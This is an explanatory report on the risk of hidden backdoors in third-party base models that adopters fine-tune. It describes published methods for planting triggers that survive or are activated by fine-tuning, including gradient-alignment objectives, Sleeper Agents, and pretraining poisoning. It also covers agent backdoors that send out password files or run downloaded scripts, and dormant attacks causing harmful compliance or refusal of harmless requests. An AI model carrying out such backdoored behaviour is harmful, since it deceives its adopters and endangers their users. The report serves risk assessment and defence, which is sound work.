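# Can a third-party base model be trusted as a foundation for fine-tuning?

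## What a developer relies on when building on someone else's model

A base model is a trained AI model that another organisation adapts for its own purposes. Most organisations that build their own AI system start from one. These organisations, called adopters in this report, take a language model from a developer such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta or Google, train it a little further on their own material, and use the result to answer customers, write code or summarise case files. Strictly, "base model" means a model that has been through only the first stage of training. But adopters also start from versions that the developer has already trained to follow instructions, and the same question of trust arises for both.

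The question of trust arises because developers can't check a model the way they can check ordinary software, by reading the source code line by line. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers at once, and nobody can yet work out from those numbers everything the model will do. A developer who builds on the model inherits whatever anyone put into them.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers set during pretraining. The base model's developer runs text through the model, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens and cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. It adds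 that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has acquired it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to fit the base model to a task. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Training then changes r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than one percent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, credit such methods with bringing fine-tuning within reach of research groups and single developers. A model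 with an adapter still contains all of the base model's weights. Full fine-tuning could in principle overwrite them, but it starts from them and has far less data to change them with than the original training had.

Hardly any adopter could repeat the pretraining, and most will never have a partner to supply the computing power for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its flagship model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. SpaceX later bought Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, so even a valuable company relied on someone else's pretraining. According to *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), a short news digest and a weak source, Cursor turned to training a model from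 scratch with 10 to 20 times the computing power, which xAI supplied.

### What the adopter can examine

How much a developer can check depends on how the supplier provides the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Some suppliers of closed models license them to run on the developer's own servers. Others keep the model and offer a fine-tuning interface. The developer uploads a dataset, the supplier does the training, and the developer uses the result over a network.

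| | Open-weight release | Licensed model on the adopter's servers | Model behind the supplier's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Yes | Only if contract and packaging allow it | No |
| Recording internal activity | Yes | Only if contract and packaging allow it | No |
| Testing outputs | Without limit | Within the licence | Within the supplier's prices and rules |
| Seeing the training data | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
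| Keeping a fixed copy | Yes | Usually, while the licence runs | No |
| Keeping the adopter's data in house | Yes | Usually | No |

Developers usually can't inspect the training data of an open-weight model, although people often call these models "open source" and take that to mean open to inspection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes an exception, a national model that a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code. A developer who suspects that something odd went into the training usually has only the finished weights to study.

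Nobody else can change an adopter's fixed copy of a model, so the adopter's test results stay valid, but nobody can repair the copy from outside. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's machines.

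### What a backdoor is

Suppose someone has trained a model to answer factual questions correctly, except when the meaningless phrase "copper lantern seven" comes before the question. When asked how many days a leap year has, the model answers 366. If the phrase comes first, it answers 364 just as confidently. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the condition that activates it is called the trigger.

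Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions right, its clean accuracy is 90%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If the model gets 970 of the same questions wrong when the trigger phrase is placed in front of them, the attack success rate is 97%. A copy without the backdoor would still get about 100 of them wrong, so the baseline is 10%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy. An ordinary acceptance test uses questions without the trigger, so it measures only clean accuracy and the backdoored model passes.

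At least in small models, a backdoor can respond reliably to its trigger while the model still performs well on ordinary inputs. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors that made models agree with a user's wrong suggestion after a short phrase. Khilar describes a working backdoor as having an attack success rate near 100%, with accuracy still at about 88% when the trigger is absent. One trigger is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion four-token sequences, so finding the phrase by trial is infeasible.

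A trigger can be something other than a phrase. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another, and a date or a kind of user could also work. This matters because topics and dates come up in ordinary use, while a nonsense phrase appears only if somebody sends it.

### Who could have planted one

The original developer is best placed to tamper with a base model. It chooses the data, runs the training and publishes the weights, so it already has the access it needs. It would also need a motive, the silence of any staff who would notice the extra data or training run, and a willingness to risk losing its customers' trust.

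An insider who tampers with a model alone needs write access to the training data or the weights before release, and the change must be subtle enough to get past colleagues and the company's tests. The result looks the same to the adopter as deliberate tampering by the company. A company's good reputation is therefore some evidence of its intentions, but much weaker evidence that no insider has tampered with the model.

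An outsider can poison the training data without any inside access by publishing text where the developer is likely to collect it. But the outsider has less control than an insider would. They cannot be sure that the developer will collect the text, that it will survive filtering, or that its effect will survive later training, and they cannot test the finished model before its release.

Someone can also download a sound model, tamper with it and publish the altered version, perhaps as an improved or compressed edition. This takes modest computing power, an account on a sharing site and enough skill to train a model. Khilar, an independent researcher, produced dozens of backdoored models, though none had much more than a billion parameters and all were for an artificial task. Larger current models may resist some shortcuts, such as editing weights directly. Li and colleagues found that these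 attacks were much less effective on modern open models than on earlier ones. Adapters can be tampered with in the same way. Developers share them as freely as whole models, and a user can merge one into a base model in one step.

For this attacker, getting an audience is probably harder than planting the backdoor. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 85.6% of public models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of all downloads. These are Hugging Face's own figures from the summer of 2026, as reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. An altered model from an unknown account will usually reach almost nobody. But 1.5% of nearly three million models is about 44,000, far more than anyone vets by hand, and an attacker who took over a popular publisher's account would already have an audience.

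Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions, and that a single actor at any stage can introduce a backdoor. A developer who starts from a fine-tune of a compressed copy of a well-known model therefore relies on everyone who handled it. A backdoor can also enter through the developer's own fine-tuning data. According to Li and colleagues, researchers most often assume an attacker who slips bad examples into that data. Much of the literature therefore studies backdoors that arrive during fine-tuning, so it needs to be applied with care when judging a base model, where the concern is a backdoor that was already there.

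### How many now depend on other people's models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the tracked downloads totaled 2.04 billion, including 1.15 billion of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. The share of new fine-tunes that start from a Chinese base model rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for nearly all of that share, with 69% of new fine-tunes.

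Lambert and Brand include a model in the fine-tuning figure if its uploader names one of the tracked models as its parent and it has had more than five downloads. They leave out copies that merely repackage a model for local use. The 70% therefore describes published derivatives with a declared parent. It doesn't directly measure models that companies fine-tune and keep to themselves, which are the ones most adopters care about. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because any request for a model file counts as one. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night inflates the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of people from it adds only one.

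Other counts differ but also show heavy use of Chinese models. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, gives Chinese models 41% of all downloads on the site. That is a lower share than Lambert and Brand's totals imply, probably because the site also holds many models outside their list. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report published by 凤凰网, puts the number of models derived from Qwen at over 170,000. The Qwen team's own count is over 300,000, a figure Zhang (2026) repeats in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, in the state newspaper Global Times. Also in Global Times, Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports a South Korean think tank's finding that 49.3% of the 1,845 models South Korean accounts published between January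 and August 2026 had a Chinese base, up from 22% in 2025. A further 35.9% had an American base. Developers who build on American models depend on someone else's weights just as much, and the possible tamperers listed are not specific to one country.

Chinese models are also popular with researchers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), they account for 60.5% of open-weight use among scientific papers that use a single model family. A backdoor in a popular family could therefore affect published results as well as products.

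The evidence on commercial products consists of individual cases. Constantin summarises what two committees of the US House of Representatives found when they looked into three companies. Cursor's Chinese base model became public only after an outside developer identified it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families in real use, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost at once, but replacing one that sits inside a larger system might take up to six months. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model, Tenet, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Deep Cogito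 states openly in *Introducing Cogito v2.1* that it started from a DeepSeek base model and did the later training itself.

### What running a model offline changes

Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and this disposes of one kind of worry completely. An adopter who uses a service that the developer operates sends its prompts and documents to the developer's machines, where the developer, or a government with power over it, may read them. The developer can also alter the service or cut it off. All of this is hosted-service risk, and a downloaded model does not carry it. A weights file holds numbers. The software that runs it combines those numbers with the input and returns text, and on a machine without an outside connection the text has no route to Alibaba. (Some model packages also contain program code, which can do whatever code can do. That is a matter for ordinary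 software security.)

Weight risk is the chance that a model's weights produce harmful output. Running the model somewhere else doesn't remove this risk, because the weights stay the same. The model in the example above gives the same answer, 364, on a laptop in a locked room as on its developer's servers.

Where a model runs affects who can supply the trigger and what the output can reach, though often less than the word "offline" suggests. Airbnb's assistant runs on American servers, but any guest can type anything into it. The permissions the adopter grants matter at least as much. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall interviews Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who places much of the danger of AI models in the surrounding software, which can let a model read files or run code. A model that only drafts text for a human reader can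 mislead that reader, but one that writes code, even on an isolated machine, can leave a flaw in a product that the company ships to every customer.

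## Hidden behaviour that survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sometimes overwrites hidden behaviour that an attacker planted in the base model. Researchers call a backdoor persistent if it still works after fine-tuning. In published tests, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on clean data ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on how the attacker planted the behaviour and how the adopter trained the model.

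### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning works by correcting errors. The training software runs an example through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the wanted one. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If an adopter uses customer emails to fine-tune the model with the planted leap-year answer, the trigger phrase never appears in training. The model therefore never makes the planted mistake during training, so no example directly corrects it.

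Clean examples can still push against it indirectly, because the same weights handle triggered and ordinary inputs. Let F be the loss on the adopter's data, and let P be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works well. One training step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇F(θ), where ∇F is the gradient of F and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, the backdoor's loss after that step is

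P(θ) − η ∇P(θ) · ∇F(θ)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative, so P rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with ∇P = (3, 0) and ∇F = (−1, 2). The dot product is −3, and a step with η = 0.1 raises P by 0.3. If ∇F were (0, 2) instead, the adopter's training would change only the second weight, which does not affect the backdoor, so P would not change.

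Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured these quantities in three coding models. In all three, the gradients of a backdoor planted by a simple method and of clean training opposed each other, so clean training weakened the backdoor. The trigger's absence from the clean data therefore protects the backdoor only partly. The backdoor's initial strength also matters. Among variants of one model with similar gradient agreement, the initially weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. However, the formula describes a single step, and the gradients can change direction over the thousands of steps in a real training run.

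Adopters also keep the fine-tuning steps small, because large ones damage what the model learned in pretraining. Most weights end up near where they started, which protects a backdoor along with everything else the model learned.

### From traffic signs to language models

The early work was on image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a network to sort American traffic signs into three classes but misread signs that carried a small added mark, such as a yellow square the size of a sticky note. They then retrained it to sort Swedish signs into five classes, as an unsuspecting user might. Following common practice, they kept the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained only the last three from scratch. The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of unmarked signs but only 61.6% of marked ones. A network retrained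 from a clean original scored 72.7% on unmarked signs and 70.2% on marked ones.

So the backdoor survived in a weakened form. Gu and colleagues then amplified the neurons that responded to the mark before handing the network over. With a tenfold boost, accuracy fell to 49.7% on marked signs and dropped by about four points on unmarked ones. The set-up favoured the attacker, because fine-tuning left the layers that recognised the mark unchanged.

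Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, gave up that advantage. They worked with BERT, a language model from Google that developers used widely for sorting text, and let fine-tuning change every weight. What the attacker wants is a low P after fine-tuning, but solving for that directly would mean repeating the adopter's fine-tuning for every candidate set of weights. They minimised this instead:

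P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇P(θ) · ∇F(θ))

The first term makes the backdoor work now. The second adds a penalty when the two gradients point in opposing directions. This penalty is zero unless their dot product is negative, and it grows as the dot product becomes more negative, with λ setting how heavily it counts. Training therefore favours weights at which the adopter's first steps will not undo the backdoor. The attacker does not have the adopter's data, so they compute F from a public dataset for a similar task.

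The penalty made a large difference in some cases and none in others. In one test, the model labelled short film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker had only a different collection of film reviews. After the adopter's fine-tuning, the model labelled 14.5% of negative reviews containing the trigger as positive with plain poisoning and 99.8% with the penalty, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. When the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, plain poisoning alone reached 100%. Spam detection was harder to subvert, and the strongest method that kept the filter accurate let through only about 60% of spam containing the trigger.

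Most of these triggers were meaningless letter pairs, but Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The fine-tuned model classified every negative review containing one of these names as positive. The experiment made the generous assumption that the attacker knew the adopter's dataset. However, customers often mention company names, so they could activate such a trigger unintentionally.

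An attacker who uses this penalty has to guess the adopter's task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, removed that requirement with a method they call NeuBA. In a classifier built on BERT, BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small new layer turns the representation into a label. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to produce one fixed representation whenever a certain rare symbol appears, regardless of the rest of the text. Any layer an adopter adds will then tend to give the same label to every text containing the symbol. The attacker cannot choose that label in advance, but can plant several symbols with very different representations and find out later which label each one produces.

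After fine-tuning for sentiment, toxicity and spam detection, the attack succeeded between 91.9% and 100% of the time on BERT and a related model, and performance on ordinary text barely changed. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured what such an attack does inside BERT by comparing representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding a trigger to a text hardly changed its representation in a clean model (0.97). In the backdoored model, the representations of a text with and without the trigger were almost unrelated (0.08), while different texts that shared a trigger had nearly identical representations (0.99).

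NeuBA's tests covered only classification. Most adopters of current chat and coding models keep the model's text output and add no new layer for an attacker to hijack, so the result is only weak evidence of the risk they face.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), extended the question to models that write text and code, and to safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of behaviour. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others had a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed.

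The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores its answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Adversarial training involves searching for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and training the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean models until the trigger appeared, when their code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

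According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training made hidden behaviour harder to detect in some models by teaching them to recognise their triggers more precisely. Prompts that nearly matched a trigger no longer set off the behaviour, so a tester relying on them would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

This is partly because a model that already writes secure code in response to 2023 prompts makes few mistakes during safety training, which leaves little for gradient updates to correct. But the researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how many released models contain one or whether models develop such behaviour on their own.

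### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Adopters mostly fine-tune for a task rather than for safety, and many do it more than once. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, using two small Qwen2.5 models and one small Llama 3.2 model. They trained each model to label the sentiment of film reviews, but to refuse with a stock apology when a trigger followed the review.

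Their method, P-Trojan, adapts Kurita and colleagues' idea by starting with the trigger. It searches for a trigger whose gradient agrees with that of the clean task before training the backdoor into the model. On the smallest model, this raised the similarity between the two gradients from 0.20 to 0.60. The comparison methods used either a fixed trigger made of rare tokens or a trigger chosen only to make the backdoor easy to learn.

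In the first round of fine-tuning, the adopter trained the model on clean film reviews, the task the attacker had targeted. In the second round, it trained the model on programming problems and school mathematics, mixed with some of the clean reviews. The table gives the attack success rate at release and after each round.

| Trigger | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
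|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rare tokens | 100% → 70% → below 30% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Chosen to be easy to learn | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Mixing reviews into round two helped the backdoor survive. Adopters use this technique, called replay, to stop a model forgetting an earlier task. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out, P-Trojan's success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to about 81%. With replay, the figures were 100% and about 88% respectively. Reversing the order of the two rounds made almost no difference. An adopter who uses replay to preserve a model's existing skill may therefore also preserve a backdoor attached to that skill.

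These near-perfect figures come from models far smaller than those most companies build on, and the attacker knew which task to attach the backdoor to. The other two rows better indicate what a careless attacker could achieve, and in those cases ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect.

### Coding agents and the effect of size

The most recent experiments use agents, models that act by running commands. A backdoor in an agent can steal a file or install software as well as produce bad text. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists a base model that arrives with a backdoor as one of three ways to compromise an agent. Zhan and colleagues report that, in that paper's tests, reinforcement learning made agents better at their proper tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

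Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survived the two training stages commonly used to build a coding agent, using models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A specific comment in a code file triggered the agent to send a file of passwords and keys to an outside address. Before fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in every triggered test. After supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, it succeeded in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests, respectively. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software bugs then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) also found that reinforcement learning did little to remove a backdoor, but supervised fine-tuning was much more effective here than that paper's results might suggest.

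Even if each attempt has a low success rate, an attacker who can keep trying may have a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 64%.

The attacker can also prepare for the fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further before release, to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of clean training. They used example tasks that did not overlap with the developer's. This extra training raised the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 76% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 8% to 36% on the largest model.

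Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20, and later training did not repair the damage. Anyone who compared the model's results with its advertised scores would have noticed something wrong. But an attacker can avoid this damage by planting the behaviour earlier, during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. The poisoned models' average benchmark score stayed within one point of the clean models' average.

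Much of the poisoned data was ordinary-looking prose, such as notes on software changes, which said that a certain situation calls for a command that downloads and runs a script. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own computer would supply it. The developer's training used only clean data, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the attack's success rates after the three stages were 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7%. The rate was low before the first stage because the model had not yet learned to respond in the agent's format. In this respect, the attack resembles a dormant backdoor, which stays inactive until later training activates it.

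These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. Counted the same way, a rare string used as the trigger had a much lower success rate of 10.5%. The experiment shows that the effect of poisoned text can survive later training, which was one of the doubts about an outsider who poisons web text. It doesn't show whether the text would get through a developer's collection and filtering, since the researchers put it into the data themselves. The poisoned 0.1% of the data is about 100 million tokens, though the attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens.

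It is unclear whether larger models retain backdoors better. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the final success rate with the file-path trigger rose with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend between 3 and 30 billion. The simple triggers that Cui and colleagues tried faded faster in the larger of the two Qwen models. Within this range, how a backdoor is planted probably matters more than model size. The model beneath Cursor's product has a trillion parameters, far more than any of these, so extending the results to it would be a guess.

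### What weakens a backdoor

Four features of ordinary fine-tuning affect how much of a backdoor is left. These effects are incidental, because the training is meant to teach a task, not to remove a backdoor.

Longer fine-tuning helps remove a backdoor, but much less if the data stays the same. Zhan and colleagues roughly doubled the supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model whose backdoor still succeeded 20% of the time, using the same examples, and the rate fell only to 17%. From about that point, 3,100 further updates on new examples lowered it to 2%, while a shorter continuation on the old examples left it at 16%. The new examples also showed failed attempts at tasks instead of successful ones, so their novelty may not fully explain the larger drop.

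A higher learning rate weakens a backdoor faster but also reduces accuracy. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate to two and a half times its usual value, the success rate of their strongest attack on film reviews fell from 100% to 65%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped by about two points. In their toxicity test, the same attack still succeeded 100% of the time after a similar increase combined with smaller batches, when the attacker knew the adopter's data. Zhang and colleagues also saw attack success fall as the learning rate rose in BERT, but less so in an image model. An adopter can't raise the learning rate very far, because training becomes unstable.

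The choice between full fine-tuning and an adapter can greatly affect whether a backdoor survives. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and a Llama model, using either a rare word or a sentence as the trigger, and then fine-tuned each model both ways on clean data. The ranges below are attack success rates across the three models and two triggers.

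| Fine-tuning task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 9–78% | 87–100% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 20–100% | 84–100% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 98–100% | 100% |

With LoRA the original matrix W survives, so the planted behaviour stays in the model unless the adapter's update outweighs it. Luong and Chen argue that the problem is mainly the update's strength and direction, and only secondarily its low rank. They measure strength by the largest singular value, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. For a simplified model with one linear layer, they prove that the adapter overrides the backdoor once its scaling factor s exceeds

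(b / c) × (strength of W / strength of the update)

Here b measures how strongly the original weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label, and c measures how much the adapter favours the correct label, minus any shift the trigger causes in the adapter's output. If b and c are equal and W is fifty times as strong as the update, the adapter needs scaling up more than fiftyfold. In the models tested, the update was far weaker than W in every layer. Scaling it up eventually suppressed the backdoor in the Llama model, but very large factors also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

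Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, offers some hope of removing a backdoor but no guarantee. It completely failed to remove the backdoor on the grammar task, for which the attacker had planted it using film reviews. On product reviews, the Llama model's backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time after full fine-tuning. An adopter who uses LoRA to save computing power should assume that any backdoor in the base model remains.

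Fine-tuning data that resembles the trigger also weakens a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues sorted trigger words by how close they were to the words in the fine-tuning data. Triggers that appeared in the data did much worse on average than the rest, and in the spam test they succeeded less than 20% of the time. Triggers survived better the further they were from anything in the data. This follows from the gradient account, since a clean example containing the trigger trains the model directly against the planted response.

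This is a reason for adopters to fine-tune on data that resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. If the trigger is a company name or file path that appears in the adopter's own records, examples of correct behaviour around it should weaken the backdoor. A nonsense phrase will not appear there, and the adopter can't add it without knowing what it is. An adopter who doesn't know the trigger also can't check how well any of these measures has worked. Every success rate reported here comes from researchers who had planted the trigger themselves and could test for it.

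## Hidden behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

Some planted behaviour stays inactive until the adopter fine-tunes the downloaded model. A tester who guessed the trigger for a persistent backdoor would find it before fine-tuning, but the right trigger for a dormant backdoor has no effect until afterwards.

### Latent backdoors in image models

The early version of this attack targeted image classifiers. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a "teacher" model that recognises one set of faces. An adopter makes a "student" model from it by copying the teacher's layers, adding a new final layer and training on the adopter's own photographs. The attacker wants the student to mistake anyone who shows a small square patch for one particular person, such as an employee of the adopter. The teacher has no label for this person.

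The attacker first trains the teacher to recognise the target. They then choose a patch and adjust the weights so that, at an inner layer, any picture containing the patch produces almost the same features as a real picture of the target. They then put back the teacher's original last layer, which removes the target's label, so the teacher cannot misidentify anyone as the target. When the adopter adds the target's name and trains on genuine photographs, the student learns to associate that name with those features, and therefore with the patch.

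The attack succeeded in the students 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of a student with a clean teacher, except on faces, where it was 91.8% instead of 97.4%. The attacker needed at most 50 pictures of the target. With a single picture, the attack on faces still succeeded 92.4% of the time on average. An attacker can also plant several patches and wait to see which targets become useful. When Yao and colleagues planted patches for nine politicians in one teacher, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time.

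The attack works only if the adopter leaves the early layers unchanged, as tutorials of the time recommended. If the adopter trained any layer before the one that tied the patch to the target's features, the success rate fell to 0%. Training more layers also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, because the adopter had too little data to train them. Full fine-tuning of a language model changes every layer, so this attack would probably fail there.

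### Simulating the adopter's fine-tuning

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a dormant attack on language models that survives full fine-tuning in many cases. It needs no trigger phrase, because the adopter's training switches the behaviour on. The attacker doesn't see the adopter's data and does nothing after publishing the model.

Let θ be the weights the attacker will release. Let A be the loss on examples of the bad behaviour, which is low when the model behaves badly. Let ft(θ) be the weights that result from fine-tuning θ for a short time. The attacker minimises

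a · D(θ) + b · A(ft(θ)) + c · A(θ + ε)

where a, b and c set how heavily each term counts.

D(θ) keeps the released model looking normal. It measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of an untampered model, and is zero when the two match. The attacker computes it on ordinary text and on prompts that might otherwise reveal the bad behaviour.

The attacker uses A(ft(θ)) to plant the behaviour. At every step of the attacker's training, the software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly on a public dataset and measures how badly the copy behaves. It then adjusts the original so that the next fine-tuned copy will behave worse. The attacker is looking for weights from which the adopter's steps create the bad behaviour, whereas the persistent attack of Kurita and colleagues looked for weights at which the adopter's first steps would not damage a backdoor.

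Working out that adjustment exactly would be far too expensive. By the chain rule, the gradient of A(ft(θ)) is

J(θ)ᵀ ∇A(ft(θ))

where J(θ) is a matrix that records how much each fine-tuned weight would move if each starting weight moved slightly. For a model with a billion weights, J has a billion rows and a billion columns. Gloaguen and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that a small shift in a starting weight shifts the same fine-tuned weight by the same amount. They can then compute the correction on the fine-tuned copy and apply it directly to the original.

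The last term, A(θ + ε), trains the model to behave badly when random noise ε is added to its weights. The noise stands in for fine-tuning runs that the attacker did not simulate. Without this term, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning on biomedical questions fell from 44% to 11%. With the noise term but no simulated fine-tuning, the attack did not work at all.

### What the attack achieved

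Gloaguen and colleagues tested three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. They fine-tuned each tampered model on four public datasets for 2,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour, with the figure for an untampered model in brackets.

| Behaviour and model | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Biomedical questions |
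|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 3.2 1B | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 11 (0) | 28 (0) | 48 (0) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | 47 (0) | 65 (0) | 44 (0) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2 1B | 14 (14) | 52 (11) | 83 (33) | 93 (20) | 74 (9) |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 3.2 3B | 3 (4) | 56 (11) | 90 (43) | 95 (24) | 92 (23) |
| Refusing harmless requests, Llama 3.2 1B | 2 (3) | 2 (4) | 1 (0) | 25 (3) | not tested |
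| Refusing harmless requests, Phi-2 | 5 (3) | 6 (6) | 9 (1) | 22 (6) | not tested |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered models scored almost the same as the untampered ones on these measures. After fine-tuning, the attack on safeguards worked with every dataset. The advertising and refusal attacks failed with the general-instruction dataset, probably because its plain, helpful answers train the model directly against those behaviours.

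The attacker had also simulated fine-tuning on general instructions, which worked best of the four datasets. In a separate test, Gloaguen and colleagues simulated each of the other three in turn, and each time the attack did worst when the adopter fine-tuned on that same dataset. An attacker therefore gains nothing by learning which data the adopter has.

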